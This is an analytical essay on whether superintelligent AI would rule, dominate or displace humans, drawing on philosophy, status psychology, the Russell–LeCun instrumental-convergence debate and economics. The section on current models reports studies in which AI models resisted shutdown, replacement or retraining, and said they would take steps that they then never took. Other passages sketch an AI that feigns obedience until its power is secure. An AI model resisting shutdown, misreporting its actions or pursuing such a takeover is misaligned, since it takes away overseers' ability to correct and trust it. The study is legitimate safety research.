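# Must humans and AI be master and subordinate? Domination, partnership and the loss of human status

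## Capability, power, domination and status are different things

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of thought. People have argued since the first computers about how building one would change humanity's place in the world. In many of the answers, one side rules the other. People keep the machines as servants, or the machines keep people as subjects or pets, or give them no particular role. Others hope for a partnership, in which each side contributes, gains, and can hold the other to account. The dispute draws on political philosophy, evolutionary biology and the psychology of rank, and much of it depends on what "above" and "below" mean.

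Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, according to *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky worried that a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defence might come to put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. People couldn't simply turn it off, because a country would depend on the system much as it depends on food. Once the computers had control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," Minsky said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." His timetable was badly wrong, but the image of humans as pets has lasted. The philosopher Robert Sparrow opened an article with it half a century later.

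In his next paragraph, which gets much less attention, Darrach reported that Minsky's colleagues at MIT's Project MAC thought a machine more intelligent than man would deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth" even without a catastrophe or any loss of control.

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the mathematician and computer science pioneer Alan Turing separated the fear of losing control from the fear of losing status. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which is possible in theory but troubles nobody, since people have lived beside both animals for a very long time without either getting much cleverer. Turing placed this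 passage among the "irrational arguments" against thinking machines, as an explanation of why people dislike the idea and not as a reason to think it false. He also declined to console listeners by naming a human trait that no machine could ever imitate.

The people Minsky imagined being kept as pets by machines may be comfortable, but they have lost control of their lives. In Turing's scenario, humans can still switch the machines off, but they are humbled as a species because they have lost their status.

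### Four ways of being above

The word "above" can refer to greater capability, which means doing better at some task or range of tasks. It can also refer to two kinds of power, or to status, which is the respect and deference that others grant a person or group. People who are high on one of these are often high on the others, which is probably why we don't usually separate them in ordinary speech.

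In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws on older work in political theory to distinguish power-to from power-over. Power-to is the capacity to achieve many different things. Money and technologies with many uses increase it because they help with almost any goal. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A hermit with a well-stocked workshop has plenty of power-to and no power-over, while a hostage-taker briefly has a great deal of power-over but very little power to do anything else.

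Superior capability does not automatically bring power, domination or status. A chess engine on an ordinary laptop can beat every living person, but it has no authority over anyone, owns nothing and holds no office, and its user can turn it off. By December 2026, AI's advantage was no longer confined to games. Bales counts protein-structure prediction and the rapid production of text and images among the fields where AI already far exceeds people, and during 2026 AI systems also settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. None of this has put an AI system in charge of a chess federation or a mathematics department. One can reply that these systems are narrow, or that their makers built them to be obedient, and that a more general system would behave differently. That may be right, but the argument then depends on generality or motive, not on superior skill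 alone.

Power-over also need not harm the people under it. Bales takes an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players do things they would not otherwise do, but they have agreed to the arrangement, and the coach uses it to sharpen their skills and advance their careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. A coach can also have this power without being able to beat any of the players at basketball.

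Political philosophers say that people are dominated when they are subject, without their consent, to a power that can interfere in their choices and that they cannot check, even if it is never used. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and Sparrow (2023) applies it to superintelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

Domination has little to do with ability, as an example without machines shows. Suppose a brilliant scientist applies for a visa, and an officer of ordinary ability may refuse any application without giving a reason. No court hears appeals. The scientist is more able, may well be richer, and is far more widely respected, but the officer still dominates her. This is true even if the officer is kind and approves every application, because the scientist will still choose her words carefully and laugh at the officer's jokes. Sparrow remarks that many women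 and many employees will recognise having to anticipate the wishes of someone who could make trouble on a whim. If a tribunal could overturn refusals, the domination would shrink or disappear, even though neither person's abilities had changed.

Definitions of domination differ slightly. Bales calls power-over domination when it is illegitimate, stays mostly neutral about what makes it illegitimate, and focuses on power that is actually exercised. Sparrow follows Pettit in holding that unchecked power is enough for domination, even if it is never used. The difference matters little for a visa office, but it matters a great deal for a superintelligence that could overrule people and never does, because whether they have grounds for complaint depends on which definition is used.

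Bales also describes a collective loss, disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. A person could keep all of her everyday power-to, with a home, friends and interesting projects, even if human decisions no longer affected that direction.

Status also differs from power. Ministers bow to a constitutional monarch but make all the decisions. People's sense of their own rank is a poor guide to who controls whom. The technology writer Kevin Kelly considers superintelligent overlords highly unlikely, but in The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves* (2022) he expects that people will sometimes feel subservient to an AI when they aren't. The opposite mistake seems at least as likely. A system that is polite, helpful and always available could hold a great deal of unchecked power without making anyone feel inferior.

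### Dominance, prestige and the pecking order

Researchers who study human rank divide status by how people come to have it. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) separates dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, from prestige, which is deference that people give freely. The paper explains prestige by the way humans learn. People who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them did better than people who copied at random. Copying works better at close range, so learners came to flatter and defer to the people they copied to stay near them. Once that habit was common, newcomers could quickly judge who was worth learning from by seeing who received deference. On this account, learners in effect exchange deference for access to knowledge. *Dominance in humans* (Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) adds that prestige draws people in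 through respect and admiration, while dominance makes them afraid and keeps them at a distance.

When people choose freely whom to defer to, their influence can still be unequal, as a recent experiment shows. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) put 800 online participants into groups of ten and asked them to judge whether there were more blue or yellow dots. Participants completed ten rounds alone, then forty more in which each made a judgement and then picked a group member to copy. An anonymous table listed how often the others had copied each member (the measure of prestige) and how accurate each had recently been.

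The researchers measured how steeply people respond to prestige. In their model, the weight that an observer gives to somebody with prestige P is (1 + P)^s, reduced by distance. Prestige makes no difference when s is 0, and weight rises in proportion to it when s is 1. When s is 1.5 or more and distance plays no part, the whole simulated population ends up deferring to one individual. The participants' measured value was 2.76, so doubling a prominent person's prestige multiplies that person's weight by nearly seven. As a result, influence in the real groups was very unequal even though nobody was coerced, but it was less unequal than in the model because participants also paid attention to accuracy.

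When people saw only one past round of accuracy, and so could not judge skill well, prestige counted more than three times as much as accuracy in their choice of whom to copy, and the link between a participant's prestige and actual skill was too weak to be clear. When they saw ten rounds, accuracy counted more than twice as much as prestige. The participants were humans copying humans on a trivial task, so any extension to AI is a guess. A natural guess is that a very accurate AI adviser could gain most of the influence in a society this way, without threatening anybody, and that people who could not check its work would follow it largely because others did. Such an adviser would have power-over in the plain sense, since people would act differently because of it. Whether it dominated them would depend on whether they could still stop listening to it, as participants in the experiment could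 by choosing somebody else on the next round.

Dominance is the more misleading of the two words. It entered the study of behaviour through the zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's work on chickens. He noticed that within any pair of hens one tends to peck and the other to give way, and he used these pairs to work out the "pecking order". Chen Zeng and colleagues describe the standard evolutionary explanation as a game in which two animals meet over a resource and each can share or fight. Because fights are harmful, selection can favour animals that use some difference between them, even an arbitrary one such as who arrived first, to settle who yields. A stable ranking spares both animals injury.

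In the study of animal behaviour, dominance describes who gives way in contests over food, mates and space. The top hen eats first, but she doesn't govern the other hens. Political rule depends on officials and soldiers who carry out orders, and on a general belief that those orders are binding. This is how a frail old man can govern millions of people who are each stronger than he is. The claim that the more intelligent party "will be dominant" is about political rule, but the word "dominant" makes that outcome sound biologically inevitable.

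The animal pattern holds only partly even among humans. Chen Zeng and colleagues point out that subordinates can withhold help that the strong need, leave for another group, or combine against a bully, which language and projectile weapons made much easier. Mobile hunter-gatherers punish domineering behaviour with ridicule, ostracism and, at the extreme, execution. Dominance still brings influence, however. In a study of more than 350 business students working in small teams, the members whom teammates rated as dominant at the start had more influence a month later. The two routes to status can also merge, because a respected leader gathers followers, and followers or an institution give the leader the means to punish. An adviser whom people obey out of respect may therefore later be able to compel them. The checks on human dominance work because the strong need the weak or can be hurt by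 them, and it would take a separate argument to show that these checks would hold against a superintelligence, or that they would fail.

The word also implies a motive. Apes compete for rank because high rank helped their ancestors get food and have offspring. An AI has no such ancestry, so if it sought power, it would have some other reason.

Dominance, as biologists use the term, is also different from domination, as philosophers use it. Dominance involves intimidation, or at least the memory of it, while domination can be entirely gentle. The owner of a much-loved spaniel, for example, decides everything about its life without ever having threatened it.

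### Three questions in one picture

Minsky's remark about pets mixes a prediction, a moral judgement and a claim about feelings, which raise separate questions. The first is whether AI's greater capability would lead to its rule over humans. The second is whether that rule would still be wrong if the AI were a benevolent superintelligence, meaning one that cares about human welfare and acts on that care (called "Friendly AI" in older texts). The third is whether a lower position would hurt the people in it.

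The answers to these three questions can combine in almost any way. In Turing's case, people are humiliated but not ruled. A contented pet has a master but feels no grievance, and Sparrow holds that it is still unfree. People could also be outclassed at every intellectual task, answer to no machine, and seldom think about it. The literature rarely takes up all three at once. Bales examines the prediction of disempowerment and mostly sets aside whether it would be bad. Sparrow grants the prediction for the sake of argument and objects to rule by machines. Neither kind of argument can settle how people would feel. The evidence on that comes from experiments on status and from the experience of people whom machines have already beaten.

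## Does greater intelligence lead to rule over others?

People who expect AI to rule over humans usually reason from how humans have treated other animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow." Humans could end up in the same position if they build machines much more intelligent than themselves.

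Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, puts the argument into a single sentence, which breaks down into two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have power over the world and over other species because of their intelligence.
2. People will build machines with superhuman intelligence.
3. So people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over machines far more powerful than they are.

This conclusion is more cautious than the popular version, in which machines take over. Turing came closer to the popular version in a 1951 Manchester lecture, when he said that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control."

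It is only loosely true that humans have power over gorillas because they are more intelligent. People as intelligent as we are lived for many thousands of years with little influence over what happened to gorillas. They gained that power through guns, roads, chainsaws, large populations and a world market for timber and minerals. All of these depend on intelligence, but they built up over generations, and an unarmed person alone in the forest cannot control a silverback, however intelligent that person is. Intelligence gives a species power when it comes with tools, numbers and organisation. A superintelligence would also have to acquire these, though it might do so much faster than humans did, since anybody with enough computers can run many copies of a program.

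Critics have also attacked the second premise. Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this does not protect chimpanzees from humans. In February 2026, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who formerly led AI research at Meta, questioned claims that superintelligence was near, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). AI's results in mathematics later that year make a very long wait seem less likely, though they don't show when superintelligence might arrive.

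Most of the dispute, however, is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Even if a machine could control people, it would need a reason to do so.

### Being smart and wanting to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the argument confuses intelligence with motivation. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and this ability doesn't supply the goal. Human reasoning, he argues, comes with an urge to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection, which is competitive, produced both. He says people who expect the same urge in a machine are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract in Popular Science from his 2018 book, compares the fear of conquest by AI to a fear that jet planes, which already fly better than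 eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Male elephants frequently fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance at all. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

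These examples are good evidence that a mind can be clever without wanting high rank. They are less relevant to the gorilla problem, because they all concern rank within a species. Humans didn't get control of gorillas by competing with them for status, and most of the people who cleared the forests had no interest in gorillas. A beaver that dams a stream floods the burrows behind it without wanting to outrank the animals that live there. Lack of ambition hasn't protected elephants and orangutans, whose survival now depends on human decisions.

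LeCun went further in a later Twitter post, predicting that humans would remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda, even after AI became more intelligent. He argued that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and that most of those staff don't want the leader's job. He expected people to design AI to be like those staff.

The comparison with staff works as long as the staff and the leader want compatible things, or the leader can dismiss anyone who doesn't. A superintelligence would not automatically meet either condition. Some rulers also began as staff. Stalin's post as general secretary, for example, was at first administrative. An AI whose aims conflicted with its owners' would have good reason to be helpful and obedient for a long time, because people would willingly let a useful assistant make more decisions and control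 more resources. It could then change its behaviour once its position was secure. LeCun's prediction therefore depends on his confidence that designers can prevent such a conflict. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects future systems to avoid this by pursuing explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares making them safe to making airliners safe.

### Power as a means

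Russell's main answer to Pinker and LeCun is that a machine could resist human control without any wish to dominate. His argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A machine would avoid shutdown even if it didn't value its own existence, because it can't reach its objective while it is off.

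After the *Scientific American* article appeared, the two sides argued about this online, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If a successful delivery is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot's best plan is therefore to press the button whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it any hatred or ambition.

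Zador and LeCun each objected that the example leaves things out. Zador pointed out that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate, and LeCun said that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out safeguards. Both points can be included by giving an attack a risk *r* of ruining the delivery and giving the robot a penalty *c* for harming a person. Pressing the button is then worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *r* + *c*, so a modest *c* is enough to make the coffee robot harmless. But if the machine's goal is worth *V* to it instead of 1, the condition becomes *pV* > *rV* + *c*, and a fixed penalty matters less as *V* grows. The designers also have to anticipate every harmful shortcut, since any they miss carries no penalty.

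Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless ways to stay on without killing anybody, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. On the question of who rules whom, this seems right, because even if the machine killed nobody, people would have lost their main check on it.

LeCun also argued that the robot would have no interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He added that people could correct a machine's objectives after a mistake, as laws correct human behaviour, and that a specialised defensive AI could defeat a rogue one. Russell found a counterexample in LeCun's own company. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell asked why. Clicks were the wrong objective, yet competent engineers had built them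 into a system that reached billions of people. Both men could fairly cite the case, because Facebook was able to change the objective, as LeCun would expect, but only after the system had been running for years.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, moderated the exchange and thought the disagreement depended on whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not, given how much harm failure could do. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones. The AI researcher Alex Turner later complained, on his site TurnTrout, that the participants should have been debating how likely it is, given the objectives a system might have, that seeking power is its best strategy or that it learns to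 seek power. The coffee robot is enough to show that a machine could seek power without wanting it, but it doesn't show how often real machines would be in that position.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad takes up a question similar to Turner's and separates three claims that people tend to treat as one. The first, which he doesn't dispute, is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The third, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

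Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more, and almost nobody tries to take over the world, partly because most people find the idea unattractive. A slightly misaligned AI, such as one that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea, would be no reason to fear for humanity. The argument that AI would take over requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or that cares so much about something else that it would sacrifice humanity for it. Thorstad finds no good evidence that training tends to produce such systems. The known cases of badly learned goals come mostly from very simple agents, such as one that learned to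 collect keys in a game and then ignored the chests that the keys open.

He also tried a famous thought experiment of Russell's on the language model GPT-4o, in which a superintelligence that must cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours to run trials. GPT-4o refused to do this and gave sensible moral reasons. That is a fair reply to the idea that an AI would misunderstand its instructions like a genie in a story. But it is weak evidence of how an AI would act, because recent tests have found that a model's answers about what it would do can differ a good deal from its behaviour.

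Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to state it exactly. The paper models an agent that maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance about its final goals by drawing its utility function at random, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. The agent values a position by the best plan it could follow from there. If one position offers every option that another does and more, the first can't be worse, whatever the agent wants. The claim that power is useful for almost any goal is true to this extent.

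In many choices, though, each position offers options that the other lacks. Whether a fleet of ships gives an agent more power than a chain of laboratories depends on what the agent is trying to do. Tarsney proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that another position could offer. Weaker systems rarely face such a choice, which makes it harder to learn about the danger by studying them.

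Drawing goals at random is a way to model ignorance, but developers aren't completely ignorant. They choose what to train, and they may be able to choose systems with no long-term goals. Bengio is now working on such systems, called "Scientist AI", at LawZero, an organisation he helped set up. He told Fortune (2026) that he was very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals or agendas. If he is right, whether AI has dangerous goals is partly up to its developers. But goal-driven agents are very useful, and a company can earn money from a system that plans and acts without supervision. A safe design protects people only if the builders of the most capable systems adopt it.

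### What humans would lose if AI gained power

Adam Bales sets these doubts aside and supposes that AI systems do acquire a great deal of power. He argues that it doesn't follow that humans must lose power. Instrumental convergence is about power-to, the ability to do things, which can grow on all sides at once. When a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. Domination, by contrast, always has a loser, because nobody can dominate without somebody to dominate. The argument that AI's gain in power must be humanity's loss therefore confuses these two kinds of power.

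Russell combines power-to and power-over when he defines power as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others." The first half describes power-to, but the second adds the ability to prevail over opposition, which is much closer to power-over. Two parties with compatible aims can both have plenty of power-to, but when their aims conflict they can't both prevail.

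Bales thinks better arguments are available, and he distinguishes three ways in which humans could lose power. The third, besides domination and disenfranchisement, is incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to make a good life for themselves by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful. One kind of loss can happen without another. A wealthy AI that employed people might dominate them but leave their home lives much as they were. In another of his scenarios, humans keep the Earth and flourish on it while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. This disenfranchises humanity, which has no say in nearly everything that happens, but it incapacitates nobody.

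According to Bales, an AI might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Such power would count as domination if it were illegitimate, which depends on the standard used. On one view he discusses, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it in order to benefit them, so an AI that pursued its own ends would dominate people even if it paid them good wages. On a looser view, it is enough that people do in fact benefit, so an AI that paid well might not be dominating them.

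How far an AI would go depends heavily on the scope of its goals. Bales compares two versions of a stock-trading system. One has the narrow goal of advising, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade. The other has the broad goal of making as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. The narrow system would gain almost nothing by running a country. The broad one might extract as much work from people as it could and try to suppress even a small chance of interference. LeCun's remark that the coffee robot stops caring about survival once the coffee arrives applies to narrow goals, but not to a goal that is never finished. Even narrow goals don't fully protect humans. If seizing control were very easy, a group of AI systems might do it for modest ends, and many systems with modest goals could together push humans aside without any of them aiming to.

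An AI would also want power over people only if its abilities fell within a middle range, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A system below this range couldn't get control. A system far above it would have little to fear from people and little use for their work, although the economic principle of comparative advantage complicates the claim about work. If AI improves gradually, it will presumably pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be able to do without people. Human subjection could also be temporary, if machines lose interest in people as their abilities grow beyond the zone.

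Pinker observes that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat." An AI needs chips, electricity and factories, and for now people supply them. This dependence limits what an AI can do against people, but it also gives it a motive to control them. The limit weakens if people voluntarily hand over the factories and power stations, and Bales lists such a transfer among the claims that would make a takeover plausible.

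Even inside the zone, force may not be the best way to get what people have. Countries obtain the products of other countries' labour through war or trade, and war is expensive and uncertain even for the side that expects to win. An AI that attacked people would face retaliation from them, from the AI systems they still controlled, and perhaps from rival AI systems that took their side. An AI might lose less by trading, and trade might also make people less of a threat, which is one reason some writers want AI systems to have legal rights. But Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each country then depends less on any other. By that reasoning, trade would keep the peace best in a world with a single advanced AI, where humans would have no rival AI to turn to for help. An AI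 could also use trade itself, together with social manipulation, to gain power over people without force.

AI systems might also harm people without ruling over anyone, by taking resources that people need, such as land, energy and raw materials. Bales quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else." This would require the AI to have extremely broad goals, but not to be in the Goldilocks zone, since it needn't want anything from people or fear them.

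The comparison with gorillas, which people most often use to argue that AI will rule over humans, is a better model of displacement than of mastery. Humans don't make gorillas work, hardly ever give them orders, and aren't afraid of a gorilla uprising. They cut down the gorillas' forest because they had other uses for it. Displacement is in one respect more worrying than mastery, because a master has some reason to keep its subjects alive.

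Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible under the strongest assumptions about AI's abilities and goals, but that the case for those assumptions remains speculative.

### What current models do when asked to stop

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare some of these arguments with the behaviour of AI models that act through software tools. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises an early set of tests by the safety organisation Palisade Research, which covered 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Several models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. The highest rate of interference was 97%, in a condition where the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere.

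Later tests have mostly found much lower rates of failure to comply. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the middle of programming and other computer tasks, and gave them a way to confirm that a request to stop was genuine. Across three collections of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%. Several rates were at or near zero, but no model complied every time across all three collections. The most common stated reasons included doubt that the request was genuine and a wish to finish the work first, although in one collection the models gave no reason for about half of the failures.

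Having a way to confirm the request to stop mattered a great deal. Without one, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23% on one set of tasks. The models most willing to stop were also the easiest to stop with a fake request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests. A low rate of resistance is therefore not always good, because anyone can control an AI that stops at anyone's request.

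*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models into situations where serving the user well meant accepting their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The models resisted in 26.4% of cases, and in 70% of those the user did not get the outcome they needed. Resistance rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers designed the situations to put pressure on the models, so these figures don't indicate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The definition of resistance also includes behaviour that is hardly an attempt to gain power. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, at 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human.

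In 37% of the cases of resistance, the model mentioned what would happen to it. Models referred to the task less often (30%), and to other people less often still (19%). Their behavior also changed with the situation in ways that fit these reasons. Models blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when it was permanent deletion, but in 12% when it was a restriction. A coding assistant resisted deleting its own memory in 10% of cases, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Some of what looks like self-preservation is therefore closer to loyalty to the people who depend on the system, although the difference may not matter to a user who has decided to switch it off.

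LeCun said AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up well, because many of these models sometimes resist shutdown even though nobody set out to make them do so. The cases involving an unfinished task closely resemble Russell's coffee robot. Those in which a model mentions its own fate are harder to explain. Language models learn from text by people, who have a survival instinct, and may be reproducing how a person or a fictional robot might react. If so, they may have indirectly acquired the evolutionary inheritance that Pinker thought machines would lack.

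The same tests give more support to LeCun's confidence in design. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, although it comes from the same developer as Claude Haiku 5.5, so the behaviour is evidently not a fixed consequence of capability. However, what models say is a poor guide to what they do. Zhang and colleagues found that the two matched in only 43% of the cases of resistance, often because the models promised a step and never took it.

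Resisting shutdown is very different from seeking to rule. The closest these tests came to a struggle over power was probably when models were asked to give up access or computing resources. They resisted in 69% of cases, more than for any other request. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) looked more broadly at whether models break rules when that would help them reach a goal. They rarely did so overall. They broke rules more often when the shortcut was more useful or indispensable for the task, while raising the stakes or threatening the model's existence had less effect. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

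### Which premises carry the weight

Most of the disagreement is no longer about whether machines will surpass humans, though the timing is still disputed. Russell's side depends less on machines wanting to dominate than on at least one very capable system having a goal so broad and overriding that it would sacrifice human control to achieve it. Without such a goal, an AI would have much less reason to subdue people or strip them of resources. The coffee robot shows that such a case is possible, but neither Tarsney's results nor the tests on current models show that it is probable.

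A second premise is that people will fail to notice or correct such a goal before the system has too much control to be stopped. LeCun's analogy with airliners fails if the first serious accident is irreversible. People's decisions about what to hand over to AI matter most for this premise. A government that put AI systems in charge of its army and power grid would make the premise far more likely to hold.

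For AI to rule in the ordinary sense, giving orders that humans obey, still more premises must hold. The AI must want something from people or fear them, and force or pressure must serve it better than a bargain. These extra premises are among the least certain in the argument, so a hostile superintelligence is less likely to rule humans lastingly than to displace them. Disenfranchisement requires the fewest premises. It could happen through many systems with modest goals, as people hand over one decision after another to machines that decide better than they do.

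## Would humans still be needed?

People who hand over one decision after another to machines may end up without the leverage that even a badly treated servant has, because somebody depends on the servant's work. The common people of ancient Rome ranked low, but the city couldn't defend itself without them. The Roman historian Livy describes how they walked out in 494 BC and stayed away until the ruling families let them have tribunes, officials of their own who could protect them.

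Humans are irrelevant when nothing important depends on what they contribute. An irrelevant person may live in comfort and take orders from nobody, but she can't win concessions by refusing to work. Whether AI would make people irrelevant is partly an economic question, because most people today are needed for the work they do.

### Selling to a better producer

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 reports or 2,000 designs a day, and a human can make one report or one design. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up two designs for each report it makes, while the human gives up only one. If she trades a report to the AI for 1.5 designs, she ends the day with half a design more than she could have made herself. The AI also gains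 half a design, because making the report itself would have meant giving up two. Both gain at any exchange rate between one and two designs per report, however large the gap in ability. Experiments on human–AI teams measure whether humans improve the AI's own work, but this trade only requires the human to free some of the AI's time.

The same numbers limit what she can earn. The AI won't give more than 2 designs for a report, because it could make the report itself by giving up 2 designs. Suppose the AI could produce 5 designs a day with the land, food and energy that keep her alive. If she has to buy them at the market price, she needs 5 designs a day and can earn at most 2. Trade would benefit both sides for as long as she lived, but she couldn't earn enough from it to survive.

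Progress in AI doesn't necessarily help her. If the AI became ten times better at everything, it would still have to give up two designs to produce a report, so her maximum pay would stay at 2 designs, while the AI could make 50 designs with the resources she lives on. If it became twice as good only at designs, her maximum pay would double to 4 designs, but the number it could make with those resources would also double, to 10.

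Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He accepts Ricardo's principle and works through an example in which trade in hot dogs and buns saves one country an hour of labour and the other country five hours. But the example assumes that every worker goes on existing. When cars arrived, people sent horses to the glue factory, because a horse's work doesn't always pay for its hay. Europeans who reached America could have traded with the people living there, but the land could be worth more to them than those people's labour.

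Yudkowsky also argues against the hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of the sunlight if it left a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give that away, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. People could buy the sunlight only if they could use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make itself, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that.

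This argument assumes an AI that wants all the energy it can get and doesn't care about people at all, and both premises are disputed. If it cared even slightly, the small amount of energy needed to support people would count in humanity's favour. The American example is also about conquest, not trade. Where courts enforce property rights, nobody loses a field just because somebody else could use it better. If the woman in the example owned the land and energy she lives on, she could keep them, and if she owned twice as much as she needed, she could rent out the rest for up to 5 designs a day and be far richer than her work could make her. The objection is strongest for people who must live on their wages or whose property nobody protects, because their position is closer to that of horses, which owned nothing and had no legal rights.

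The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, agrees that comparative advantage didn't save horses, which competed with other uses for city land and their keepers' time. He thinks humans can do better if something limits the amount of AI but not the number of humans, and computing power, or "compute", may be such a limit. In his example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment, while an AI doctor using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000. The same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. It therefore makes sense to use the compute for engineering and leave the appointment to the human, although the AI is five times better at it.

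If the AI's owners ran out of chips, the land and energy that the woman lives on would yield no extra designs, so nobody would outbid her for them. Smith argues that chips may well stay scarce, because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. But he admits that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Similarly, farming for distant markets probably worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. When Smith republished his 2024 essay in 2026, he added that he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy, so his reply depends on politics as well as on comparative advantage.

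Even if nobody starves, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good jobs. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, it implies nothing about wage levels or the number of jobs. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people may go on preferring human athletes and companions, but this preference may support few jobs. People still keep horses for pleasure, but there are far fewer horses than before the car.

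### An economy that wouldn't miss its workers

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages in the long run, assuming that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that compute keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This makes it possible to automate all such work, but not necessarily worthwhile.

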